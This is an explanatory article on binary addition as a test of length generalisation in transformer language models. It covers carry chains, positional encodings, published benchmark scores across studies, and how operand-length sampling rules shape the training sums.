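# Binary addition as a test of length generalisation in language models: how operand lengths are sampled and how digits line up

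## Binary addition, transformers and length generalisation

Binary addition is the addition of two numbers in base two, where the only digits are 0 and 1. Neural network researchers use it as a small test with answers that can be checked exactly. They train a transformer, the network design behind essentially all current large language models, on sums of short binary numbers and then try it on longer ones. The answers should stay right if the model has learned something like the column method taught in school, and go wrong if it has learned patterns that fit only the lengths in the training data.

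### Adding by columns

In 1011 + 110 (11 + 6 in decimal), the two binary numbers are the operands, and digits with the same place value (ones, twos, fours and so on) form a column. Addition starts with the ones column and moves to higher place values. In each column, the two operand digits are added to any carry from the previous column, with a missing digit counted as 0. The sum's digit in that column is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and a total of two or more carries 1 to the next column.

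| Column | Operand digits | Carry in | Total | Sum digit | Carry out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | propagate |
| twos | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | generate |
| fours | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | propagate |
| eights | 1 and blank | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | propagate |
| sixteens | blank and blank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | kill |

From the bottom row to the top, the sum digits read 10001, or 17.

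The names in the last column come from circuit design. A generate column holds 1 and 1 and always sends out a carry. A kill column holds 0 and 0 and never sends one out. A propagate column holds one 1 and one 0, and it sends out a carry exactly when it receives one. Each column's kind depends only on its operand digits, and the carries can be worked out from the kinds.

In the example, the carry from the twos column passes through the fours and the eights and becomes the top digit of the answer. This is a carry chain, which consists of a generate column and the unbroken run of propagate columns above it. Because of carry chains, addition can't be done by looking up each column separately. If the twos digit of the first operand changes from 1 to 0, the sum becomes 1001 + 110 = 1111, and four of the five columns of the answer change.

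### How a transformer writes a sum

A language model processes text that has been split into units called tokens. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one token for each bit, one for the plus sign, one for the equals sign and one for a mark that ends the answer. They also use operands of equal length and write them from the lowest digit up, while other experimenters make different choices. With one token per symbol, "1011 + 110 =" is nine tokens long. The answer takes six more, five for its digits and one for the end mark.

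The transformers in these experiments are mostly decoders, the kind that generates text. A decoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

The attention step comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The layer computes three new vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it scores every position *j* by taking the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*. Softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result for position *i* is the weighted sum of the values. In a decoder, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight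 zero, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the vector at the last position determines one new token, which the model appends to its input before running the whole computation again. Writing 10001 and the end mark therefore takes six runs. For each digit, attention has to combine the two operand digits in one column with enough of the lower columns to determine the carry. The distance between these digits depends on the lengths of the operands.

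### How a transformer represents position

Attention scores depend on what the vectors contain, and nothing described so far gives the model a token's position. Li (2026) states in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, without a mask, shuffling the inputs to attention shuffles the outputs in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. Addition requires information about order, because the strings 1011 and 1101 contain the same tokens but represent 11 and 13. Positional encoding is the information a transformer receives about each token's position, and four kinds matter for the addition experiments.

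- With no positional encoding, often abbreviated NoPE, the model has only the mask to go by.
- A learned absolute encoding trains one vector for position 1, another for position 2 and so on, and adds it to the vector of whichever token stands there.
- A relative encoding adjusts the attention score between two tokens according to the distance between them.
- A rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that position enters their dot product only through the distance between them.

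A decoder without positional encoding can still infer position from the causal mask, which lets the third token attend to three tokens and the hundredth to a hundred. If a layer spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a share of 1/*t* at position *t*, so the share determines the position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that such a decoder can recover absolute positions in its first layer.

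Each kind has a different problem with inputs longer than the training data. Learned absolute vectors are "inherently undefined outside of the training length range" (*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, 2026). A rotary encoding gives an angle for every position, but Li warns that this does not make the model reliable beyond the training length. Some pairs of dimensions rotate so slowly that they never complete a turn within that length, so longer inputs produce angles on which the model has not been trained. Without any encoding, the signal from the mask weakens at later positions. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that, if attention is spread evenly, two positions ten tokens apart around position 1,000 average over sets of tokens that are 99% the same.

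Rotary encoding is now the standard choice in language models, according to *LeRoPE* (2026). Dawes and colleagues describe a newer type of model, including Kimi K3, that has no explicit position encoding in its full-attention layers and alternates these with layers that mix information mainly between neighbouring tokens. Much of the work on addition uses small models trained from scratch, and all four kinds of encoding appear among them.

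### Length generalisation

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers usually train a model on problems up to a fixed length and test it on longer ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled training lengths evenly from 1 to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained on binary sums with operands shorter than 20 digits and tested at lengths from 20 to 60 in steps of 5. They use the same example sum as above, with the shorter operand padded to 0110. *The Imitation Game* (2025) illustrates length generalisation with a model that trains on additions of 10 to 30 digits and maintains its performance on additions of 30 to 50 digits.

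Testing on longer inputs can show whether a model's method works beyond the training length, which fresh inputs of the same length cannot. There are 4²⁰ ordered pairs of 20-digit binary strings, about 1.1 trillion, and no training run of this kind covers more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that answers unseen 20-digit sums correctly has therefore learned something general about 20-digit sums, but its method may depend on that length. Suppose both operands always have 20 digits and the model combines token 7 with token 28 whenever it needs the seventh digit from the left. This rule always picks the right pair at 20 digits but fails at 21, because the second operand starts one token later. The column method doesn't rely on fixed token positions, so it works the same way at both lengths.

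In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) explain why a transformer could pass such a test. Positional encoding aside, a fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of any length. If that function is the right procedure, it also works on long inputs. Their example is counting from *a* to *b*. The model can find the two endpoints in the prompt, look at the last number it wrote, stop if this equals *b* and otherwise write the next number. No step depends on the length of the sequence. Models they trained on counts of up to 50 numbers could count through 100 numbers almost perfectly.

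Sorting gives more direct evidence that models with the same accuracy at the training length can use different methods. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, varying only the random starting weights. All the models they compared sorted these lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer from each model, some kept full accuracy and the others dropped to about zero, so the two groups had been sorting in different ways. On longer lists, the models that needed both layers stayed almost perfect, while those that used only one failed.

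The reason for this failure also matters for addition. In a long list drawn from a fixed range, neighbouring values are close together, and the one-layer method could not sort runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists. This flaw had gone unnoticed because random lists of 16 rarely contained such runs. Accuracy on longer inputs may therefore drop because of the length itself or because longer inputs include more cases that were rare in training. However, when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-layer solutions generalised better than the more elaborate ones.

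Accuracy can drop abruptly as length increases. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a transformer reverses strings of 40 symbols without error but performs at chance by length 50. The paper's own architecture, trained on lengths 1 to 40, generalised to length 500 in 27 of the 30 runs that had fitted the training lengths.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call success at longer lengths "a natural test" of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying patterns. That seems about right, though failure needs more careful interpretation than success, because a model may combine columns correctly and still fail when its positional encoding does not work at longer lengths. Gatmiry and colleagues overstate this problem when they say that any model which encodes absolute position is structurally unable to generalise to longer sequences. The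 counting models of Zhou and colleagues generalised with learned absolute encodings. Their training inputs packed many sequences one after another, which trained the later positions even though each count was short. Zhou and colleagues still expect some decay in performance at great lengths from finite precision and imperfect training, and they do not claim that the weights contain the procedure a person would write down.

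### Exact match and per-digit accuracy

Two measures of accuracy are common. Per-digit accuracy is the share of digits that are correct, and exact-match accuracy is the share of sums in which every output token is correct. Kuo and colleagues count the end mark as one of these tokens in their experiments.

Per-digit accuracy and exact-match accuracy can differ widely. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets a whole 50-digit answer right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The same model would score 82% on 20-digit answers and 55% on 60-digit answers, so its exact-match accuracy falls with length even though its per-digit accuracy stays the same. To reach 99% exact match at 50 digits, it would need to get about 99.98% of digits right.

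Errors in addition are not independent. If a model adds 1011 and 110 but loses the carry from the twos column, it writes 1101 instead of 10001, which makes three digits wrong. At a given per-digit accuracy, clustered errors leave more sums fully correct. If digits went wrong only in blocks of three, 99% per digit would mean about 85% exact match at 50 digits. Neither score can replace the other, because without any assumption about how errors cluster, 99% per digit at that length is compatible with anything from 50% exact match (every faulty sum has one wrong digit) to 99% (every digit of every faulty sum is wrong).

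### Why binary rather than decimal

Much of the research on addition uses decimal numbers, but binary addition is simpler. Counting the carry, one column has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases in binary and 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 in decimal. A model can learn eight cases quickly, so the hard part is finding the right digits and following the carries. Each binary digit is one token, so the columns stay separate in the input, whereas the tokenisers of general language models often merge several characters into one token. Even modest numbers are long in binary. The largest 20-digit binary number, 1,048,575, has only seven decimal digits.

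The bigger difference is in the carries. A decimal column propagates an incoming carry when its two digits add up to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. In binary, 2 of the 4 pairs propagate a carry. With random digits, the probability that three columns in a row propagate is 1 in 8 in binary and 1 in 1,000 in decimal. Random binary sums therefore test carry propagation far more often, though they still seldom contain a chain that runs the whole length of the operands.

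Per-digit accuracy is harder to interpret in binary because random guessing gets half of the digits right, compared with a tenth in decimal. Consider a model that adds each column correctly but ignores every carry. It gets about half its digits right in either base, because with random operands about half of all columns above the lowest few receive a carry. In decimal, that score is well above the 10% baseline and shows that the model has learned something about columns, but in binary it is no better than guessing. Exact match avoids this problem, since the chance of guessing 50 binary digits in a row correctly is about one in 10¹⁵.

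## The main versions of the test and their scores

Published scores for binary addition beyond the training length range from 0% to 100%. They come from different networks and different tests. The tests vary in operand format, definition of length and marking rules, so scores from different papers seldom measure the same thing.

### The Neural GPU and its 2,000-bit sums

An early success came from the Neural GPU, a non-transformer network that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, then updates the grid repeatedly with the same weights. In each update, a cell uses information only from nearby cells. The number of updates equals the number of input symbols, so the Neural GPU computes for longer on longer sums, whereas a standard transformer passes every token through the same fixed number of layers.

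In this version of the test, the operands stand one after the other, lowest digit first, with zeros filling up the shorter one. The sum 5 + 14 becomes 1010+0111, and the right answer is 11001, or 19. Two operands of *d* bits make 2*d* + 1 input symbols. An easier format would give the network both digits of a column at the same moment, and a machine that stores only whether there is a carry can add numbers that way. The test uses the sequential format because it also suits harder functions such as multiplication.

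Training covered operands of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples for each length. The network moved on to longer operands only after it got most sums at the current length fully right. For example, it had to get most 6-bit sums right before it saw 7-bit numbers. Two recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, were trained for comparison. One had a stack as extra memory and the other had an attention mechanism. The scores are exact-match accuracies.

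| Bits per operand | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with stack | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU's column reports the best of 729 training runs, one for every combination of three values for each of six settings. Many runs could add 40-bit or even 200-bit numbers, but only a few added 2,000-bit numbers without error. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained Neural GPUs that got over 99% of long random sums fully right, but found that they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 digit positions, which random sums almost never require.

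### Transformers near chance

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test whether the theory of computation predicts which networks generalise to longer inputs. Their version of binary addition has no padding. Numbers are written with the lowest digit first, although the paper's example, 10010 + 101 = 10111, is only correct with the highest digit first (18 + 5 = 23). The length of the whole input was spread evenly from 1 to 40 in training and from 41 to 500 in the test.

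Their main transformer is an encoder, so every position can attend to every other one, and it produces all the digits of the answer at once. They append one blank token for each digit of the answer and read the answer off at those positions. The blanks give the network the length of the answer, but unlike a decoder, it can't look at digits it has already written. The score is the share of correct digits, averaged over all the test lengths. For each kind of network, they report the highest score from any run. For the transformer, that is the best of 150 runs, with ten random starts for each combination of three learning rates and five choices of positional encoding.

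That best run scored 54.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A recurrent network with a memory tape it can step and jump along scored 100% in its best run, so this version of addition can be learned from short sums.

Delétang and colleagues also checked whether the transformer was just too small or had trained too briefly. They trained encoders of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 layers for 100,000, 1 million and 10 million steps. All fifteen combinations scored between 50.8% and 55.9%. A 10-layer model trained for 1 million steps scored highest, while the deepest model with the longest training scored 51.1%. Each step used 128 sums, so the longest runs trained on 1.28 billion sums. These results make it hard to argue that such an encoder only needs more short examples. Delétang and colleagues also describe a hard limit on what scaling can achieve, but these runs don't establish one, because they all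 used one type of positional encoding and one way of producing the answer.

The choice between an encoder and a decoder affects the score on addition. A decoder scored 69.0% in its best run and 60.2% on average. Delétang and colleagues say the decoder performs roughly as well as the encoder, which is fair for most of their tasks but not for addition.

An average over lengths up to 500 also doesn't show at which lengths a model fails. Suppose a model adds perfectly up to length 80, twice the training length, and guesses every digit at longer lengths. It would get every digit right at 40 of the 460 test lengths and half the digits right at the other 420, for a score of 54.3%, exactly what the encoder got. By the same arithmetic, a model that is perfect up to length 215 would score 69.0%. The scores fit equally well with models that are slightly better than guessing at every length. One piece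 of evidence, from the task of reversing a string, favours a decline with length. The encoder's first-layer activations at length 50 resembled those at the training lengths, but at length 150 they looked completely different. Either way, "near chance" here mostly describes performance on inputs far longer than the training ones, since 400 of the 460 test lengths are above 100.

More recent scores at length 500 depend heavily on the position signal the network receives. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, three runs of the paper's own architecture with a step counter scored between 95.3% and 99.7% on binary addition at that length. Three runs with graded clock signals scored between 48.2% and 49.4%.

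### Unpadded sums in the ordinary digit order

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the version closest to the way people write sums. The paper presents a theory of which tasks transformers generalise on and tests it on eight algorithmic tasks, including addition. In its example, the input is a start mark followed by 101+10=, and the model has to write 111 and an end mark. The shorter operand gets no leading zeros, and the highest digit comes first in both the operands and the answer.

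They define length as the number of digits in the two operands plus two, for the plus and equals signs. The example has length 7, and the shortest possible sum, with two one-digit operands, has length 4. For each training example, they draw a length uniformly from 4 to 50, split its digits randomly between the two operands, and fill both with random bits. The model trains only on predicting the answer and the end mark.

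The models are GPT-2-type decoders trained from scratch, with either learned absolute positional encodings or none. Huang and colleagues use random offsets to keep the learned encodings from failing at positions that short sums never reach. Each sum starts at a random point in a range long enough for the longest test inputs, so one sum may occupy positions 3 to 40 and the next 90 to 127. This trains all the position vectors, but no training sum has two digits 100 positions apart.

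The test has three bins, covering lengths 4 to 50, 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. Each contains 2,000 sums drawn at the start of the experiment, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Accuracy in the first bin shows whether the model has learned the task at all. Huang and colleagues use the second bin to choose between models, so they treat only the third as a measure of length generalisation.

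The model for each task was chosen from 54 combinations of 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 attention heads, three widths and two learning rates. Of the combinations that reached 100% accuracy in the first bin, the one that did best in the second was selected. Sorting needed only one layer. Models with four layers reached 100% in the first bin even when copying strings with repeated symbols, a task on which transformers generalise badly.

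For addition, none of the 54 combinations reached 100% even on lengths up to 50. The experimenters therefore used a much larger model, with 12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers (about 85 million weights in its layers), and doubled the maximum training time to 60,000 steps. They note that the large model's accuracy on the training lengths often stopped at around 99%, which is about 20 wrong answers in a bin of 2,000 sums. For tasks a small model could learn, they averaged five runs that had all reached 100% in the first bin. They dropped this condition for the large model, so the addition scores include runs that never fully learned the short sums.

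The large model failed on longer sums, both with learned position embeddings and with no position encoding. Huang and colleagues plot the accuracy in each bin as a curve and group addition with parity and the copying of repetitive strings, as tasks on which their transformers do not length-generalise. The errors already present in the first bin explain little of this failure. Answers in the third bin are on average about five times as long as those in the first, so if the error rate per digit had stayed the same, exact match would have fallen only from 99% to about 95%.

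The experiment is less conclusive about what a better-chosen model could do. Huang and colleagues searched through many combinations because they had noticed in preliminary runs that models with perfect accuracy on the training lengths can differ on longer inputs. The search did not help with addition, because they had only one large design to fall back on, with at most two learning rates. Training was also short, at about 3.8 million sums (60,000 steps of 64 sums each), one three-hundredth of the number in the longest runs of Delétang and colleagues. Those longer runs make it less likely that training time was the problem, though they used encoders and the opposite digit order.

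### What "length 150" means

Papers measure the length of a sum differently, so a sum of length 150 in one paper can be about twice as long as a sum of length 150 in another. In the experiment of Huang and colleagues, a sum of length 150 has 148 operand digits, or 74 per operand if the two are equally long. Kaiser and Sutskever count the digits of only one operand, as do Kuo and colleagues in their work on looped transformers. For them, length 150 means two operands of 150 digits each, which would be length 302 in Huang and colleagues' count.

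The table below converts the lengths to counts that include both operands, the plus sign and an equals sign, even if the original format has no equals sign.

| Study | Network | Operands | Digit order | Longest in training and test, as stated | Longest in the common count | Score | Result on longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and Sutskever | Neural GPU | zero-padded | lowest first | 20 and 2,000 bits per operand | 42 and 4,002 | exact match, best of 729 runs | 100% |
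| Delétang and colleagues | transformer encoder | unpadded | lowest first | 40 and 500 symbols in total | 41 and 501 | per digit, best of 150 runs | 54.3% |
| Delétang and colleagues | transformer decoder | unpadded | lowest first | 40 and 500 symbols in total | 41 and 501 | per digit, best run | 69.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | transformer decoder | unpadded | highest first | 50 and 150 symbols in total | 50 and 150 | exact match, average of runs | failure |

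The training sums are about the same size in every version. Kuo and colleagues' longest training operands have 19 digits, which gives a length of 40 in the common count. The test lengths differ far more. Kuo and colleagues test up to a length of 122 and Huang and colleagues up to 150, about three times the training length. Delétang and colleagues go up to twelve times the training length, and Kaiser and Sutskever to nearly a hundred times. A model that is reliable up to three times its training length would do well on Kuo and Huang's tests and look close to useless on Delétang's.

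Counting the total length also means that, when the operands can differ in length, a longer sum can have a shorter answer. Two 39-digit numbers make a sum of length 80, well outside the training range of Huang and colleagues, but that range includes sums with a 47-digit operand, which have longer answers.

### Comparing one score with another

Exact match can't be higher than per-digit accuracy averaged over the same sums, so the encoder of Delétang and colleagues got at most 54.3% of its sums fully right. If the digits in its wrong answers were no more accurate than guesses, it got about 9% of its sums fully right.

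High per-digit scores are the most likely to mislead. Delétang and colleagues count a network as successful if its per-digit score is at least 90%, but such a network may get few long sums fully right. An experiment on multiplication shows how per-digit and whole-answer scores can differ. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) trained five models to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested them on numbers of 2,000 bits. All five got more than 90% of the output bits right, and two got more than 99%, but many of the long answers contained at least one mistake. The best model got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong, and the researchers concluded that none of the five had truly inferred the algorithm.

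A third measure makes the task easier. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports "teacher-forced" accuracy on addition, where the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own. If the digits run from lowest to highest, the model can work out the carry by looking back only one column, at the operand digits and the correct sum digit. For example, if the operand digits are 1 and 0 and the sum digit is 0, a carry came in, so a carry also goes out. A model that writes its own answer can use the same method, but only if its previous digit was right. Even on this easier measure, accuracy in that paper falls once the operands are longer than the 1 to 8 digits used in training.

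Other researchers report a length instead of a percentage. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), several models trained on binary operands of at most 3 digits reach the test's upper limit of 5,000 digits per operand. That is far beyond the Neural GPU's result, but these models learned from 25 to 75 records of the procedure being carried out, rather than from sums and answers, so they had to imitate steps that the other networks in this section had to discover. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) likewise tracks what it calls robust length generalisation during training.

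It also matters whether a score comes from the best run or an average over runs. The tape network of Delétang and colleagues scores 100% on addition in its best run but averages 74.3% over random starts. Price and colleagues report how often training succeeds. They ran about 15 random starts on each of 13 tasks, and 41% of the runs with the smallest Neural GPU got at least 99% of the longer test cases right, against 53% with larger ones. A best score shows that training can find a solution but gives little information about how often it will. The encoder failed even in the best of 150 runs, which is stronger evidence against it than a low average would be.

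Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Price and colleagues tested the same small Neural GPU on sums in three formats, and it had the most trouble with unpadded operands. Across studies, broad outcomes are safer to compare than percentages, but the choice of positional encoding can affect even those. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that transformers need different encodings to length-generalise on different tasks.

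Delétang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that transformers trained on short unpadded sums did not learn to add long ones. The two groups wrote the digits in opposite orders and measured accuracy differently, so neither choice can explain the failure by itself. But both groups left the shorter operand unpadded and fixed the total length of the input rather than the length of each operand, and their results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from those two decisions.

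## How the lengths of the operands are drawn

Operand-length sampling is the rule for choosing the lengths of the two operands in each training sum. It determines how often the lengths differ and by how much. When the shorter operand is not padded, the rule also determines the overlap, which is the number of columns where both operands have a written digit. Experimenters use four rules, which produce very different sums.

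### Four sampling rules

The simplest rule is to draw both operands uniformly from the integers below 2ⁿ. Half of these integers have the full *n* binary digits, a quarter have *n* − 1, an eighth have *n* − 2 and so on, because each extra digit doubles the number of integers available. Short operands are therefore rare. With *n* = 20, one operand in 1,024 has ten digits or fewer, and both operands are that short in about one sum in a million. The two operands have the same length in a third of sums, and the average difference in length across all sums is 1.3 digits.

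In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a decimal variant of this rule. They drew the second operand uniformly from the numbers of up to five digits and the first from a fixed set, usually of 5,000 values. The skew towards long numbers is stronger in decimal than in binary, because 90% of the integers below 100,000 have five digits. If both operands are drawn uniformly from that range, they have the same length in about 82% of sums.

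Another rule gives both operands the same number of digits. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) uses it for binary addition and writes every answer with one digit more than the operands, even if the extra digit is 0. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, fixed the length at ten digits for every operand in their decimal sums. Drawing integers uniformly below 2ⁿ and padding them with leading zeros to *n* digits also produces operands of equal length, and is equivalent to drawing *n* random bits for each operand.

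The two lengths can also vary independently, for instance with each drawn uniformly from 1 to *n*. The shorter operand then has (*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/(6*n*) digits on average and the longer one (*n* + 1)(4*n* − 1)/(6*n*). For large *n* these are about a third and two thirds of *n*, so about half of the columns contain a digit from only one operand. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) also let the two operands have different lengths, with up to 50 digits each in training.

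Huang and colleagues choose the total length first, then give a random share of the digits to the first operand and the rest to the second. For a given total, a longer first operand therefore means a shorter second one.

The table compares the four rules for sums with at most 48 operand digits. The last column counts ordered pairs of lengths, so a 3-digit number plus a 5-digit number and the reverse count as two pairs.

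| Rule | Equal lengths | Average overlap | Average longer operand | Columns with one digit | Length pairs up to this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| integers uniform below 2²⁴ | 1 in 3 | 22.3 | 23.7 | 6% | 576, most of them very rare |
| equal lengths, 24 digits each | always | 24 | 24 | none | 24 |
| independent lengths, each from 1 to 24 | 1 in 24 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 48% | 576 |
| 48 digits split at random | 1 in 47 | 12.3 | 35.7 | 66% | 1,128 |

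### What a random split produces

The figures in the last row are for a 50-token sum in the format of Huang and colleagues, which has 48 operand digits. The first operand has 1 to 47 of these digits, with every length equally likely. As its length increases, the length of the shorter operand rises from 1 to 24 and then falls back to 1. These 47 values add up to 24² = 576, so the operands overlap in 576/47, or about 12, columns on average, and the longer operand averages about 36 digits. The lengths are equal only when both operands have 24 digits, which has a probability of 1/47.

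About two thirds of the columns therefore contain one digit and a blank. In these columns, the sum digit equals the operand digit unless a carry arrives. In about half of all sums, a carry leaves the columns where the operands overlap. It stops at the first 0, so on average only about one of the single digits changes per sum. In 1011010 + 11 = 1011101 (90 + 3 = 93), the five highest columns have one digit each. A carry changes the lowest of the five from 0 to 1, and the other four, 1011, are unchanged.

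Most of the answer is thus a copy of the high-order bits of the longer operand. The transformers of Huang and colleagues also fail to copy strings of random bits longer than those in training. A model may therefore get a long sum wrong because it fails to track its position while copying, even if it handles the carries and the overlapping columns correctly.

A model could also do well on these sums by adding the overlapping columns correctly and copying all the single digits unchanged. On 50-token sums, this shortcut would get about 97% of the digits right and about half of the answers completely right, even though it never passes a carry beyond the overlap. It doesn't help when the operands are equally long, because there are no single digits to copy.

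Huang and colleagues draw the total length uniformly from 4 to 50 in training, so most training sums are shorter than the ones just described. Over the training range, the overlap averages 6.5 columns and never exceeds 24. About 5.5% of training sums have operands of equal length, and more than a third of those add two one-digit numbers.

The test sums differ from the training sums in more than one way. In the middle test bin, with lengths from 51 to 100, about 35% of sums have two operands of at most 47 digits. Training included operands of each of those lengths, so only the combination is new. In the longest bin, with lengths from 101 to 150, every sum has an operand of at least 50 digits, which is longer than any in training. The operands in this bin overlap in 31 columns on average. In about 40% of the sums, the overlap is 24 columns or fewer, so the number of columns to add is within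 the training range, but at least 51 columns have a single digit to copy, compared with at most 46 in training.

### Length pairs and fixed positions

Training on sums of up to 50 tokens covers every pair of operand lengths that adds up to 48 digits or fewer. One pair totals 2 digits, two pairs total 3, and so on up to 47 pairs that total 48, which makes 1,128 pairs. If both operands must have the same length, the same limit allows only 24 pairs.

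No pair of lengths is rare in the training data. Huang and colleagues' large model trained on about 3.8 million sums, so each pair of lengths totalling 48 digits appeared about 1,700 times. Short pairs appeared far more often. About 82,000 sums had two one-digit operands, although only four distinct sums of this kind exist.

The number of pairs matters because a model could solve short sums with rules tied to token positions. A rule that counts positions from the start of the sum would need a separate version for each of the 1,128 pairs, compared with 24 when the lengths are equal. More variety could push a model towards a general method, since many separate versions are hard to learn. It could also just make the training sums harder to fit. The large model often stopped at around 99% accuracy on the training lengths, which fits the second possibility but doesn't by itself show that the variety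 of lengths was the cause.

### Two details of the random split

Huang and colleagues define the first operand's length as uniform from 1 to LEN − 2, where LEN is the total length. With LEN = 50, the first operand could take all 48 digits and leave the second empty. But their smallest LEN is 4, just enough for two one-digit operands, so they probably meant the upper limit to be LEN − 3, which the figures above use. The difference is small for long sums. With the printed range, 1 in 48 of the 50-token sums would have an empty operand, and the average overlap would be 12.0 columns instead of 12.3.

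Their treatment of leading zeros could matter more. They choose the lengths first and then fill the operands with random bits. If the first bit is also random, half of all operands start with a 0, and three quarters of sums contain at least one such operand. The overlap stays the same because it counts written digits. But if the answer is written without leading zeros, as in 0010 + 01 = 11, the model also has to determine how many digits to leave out before it can write the first one. If every operand starts with a 1, this step is unnecessary, and the answer is always as long as the longer operand or one digit longer. The printed definition fits either reading, and only the code that generated the sums can show which is correct.

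### How the training sample changes what a model learns

These figures follow from the sampling rules, but they don't show how much the rules affect learning. Huang and colleagues trained on unpadded binary sums with only one rule, so their results can't be used to compare rules. The experiments below vary the training sample or leave out parts of it, but they all use decimal numbers, so any conclusion drawn from them about unpadded binary sums is an inference.

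A transformer needs very little training to add numbers of a single fixed length. Zhong and Andreas used two-layer transformers and left the attention and feed-forward weights at their random starting values. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions, and the last step, which converts vectors into output tokens. With ten-digit operands written lowest digit first, the median accuracy over ten random starts was 100%. When they also left the position vectors untrained, accuracy fell to 48.5%. Trained position vectors are especially useful in this task because each column of digits always occupies the same places in the input. Zhong and Andreas tested only ten-digit operands, so their results don't show how accurate the models would be at other lengths.

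In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of leaving out parts of the training sample. They trained small decoders on sums of numbers with up to three digits. The results below are for models that write the least significant digit of the answer first.

- Hiding half of the 1,000 possible numbers from training did no harm, and the model got 100% of the sums with hidden numbers right.
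- Hiding the digit 5 from the ones place lowered overall accuracy from 99.97% to 93.31%. On sums with a 5 in that place, accuracy was 66%.

In further experiments, models trained on every operand length except one struggled with the missing length. Models can evidently handle numbers missing from the training data much more easily than missing lengths. This matters for the choice of sampling rule, because drawing integers uniformly from a large range leaves out short operands almost entirely.

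### Balanced sampling

Balanced sampling corrects this skew by including rare kinds of sums more often than they would occur by chance. In three-digit decimal addition, about 100 of the million possible pairs (0.01%) consist of two one-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues put all 100 into a training set of 10,000 sums, along with 900 two-digit and 9,000 three-digit sums. They also balanced the number of carries, with about 2,500 sums each for zero, one, two and three carries.

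Both kinds of balancing improved accuracy over uniform sampling. The model trained on uniformly drawn numbers did relatively poorly even on two-digit sums, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the small number of such examples in its training set. Balancing the carries changes the data much less than balancing the lengths, because uniform sampling already produces zero, one, two and three carries in about 17%, 36%, 34% and 14% of three-digit sums. Lee and colleagues padded the operands with zeros in this comparison and tested sums of up to three digits, so the result is evidence about how well models learn the lengths in the training set. It leaves open whether balancing helps with longer sums.

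Researchers still balance their samples by number of carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) uses a million multiplications of four-digit numbers and skews the sample so that every carry count from 0 to 7 is well represented, since examples with many carries are rare under uniform sampling.

The same problem arises when a model has to decide which of two numbers is larger. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, point out that uniformly drawn four-digit numbers seldom share their leading digits, so the training data contains few hard cases. One pair in nine has the same first digit, and one in 9,000 is identical. A uniform training set of 45,000 pairs, the size they use, would contain about five identical pairs. Their balanced version has five equally likely groups, in which at least the first zero, one, two, three or four digits match, so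 identical pairs make up at least a fifth of the data.

### Which digits a model learns first

Sampling may also affect the order in which a model learns the digits. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. The models learned the most significant digit of the sum first and the least significant last, even when they had to write the digits in the opposite order.

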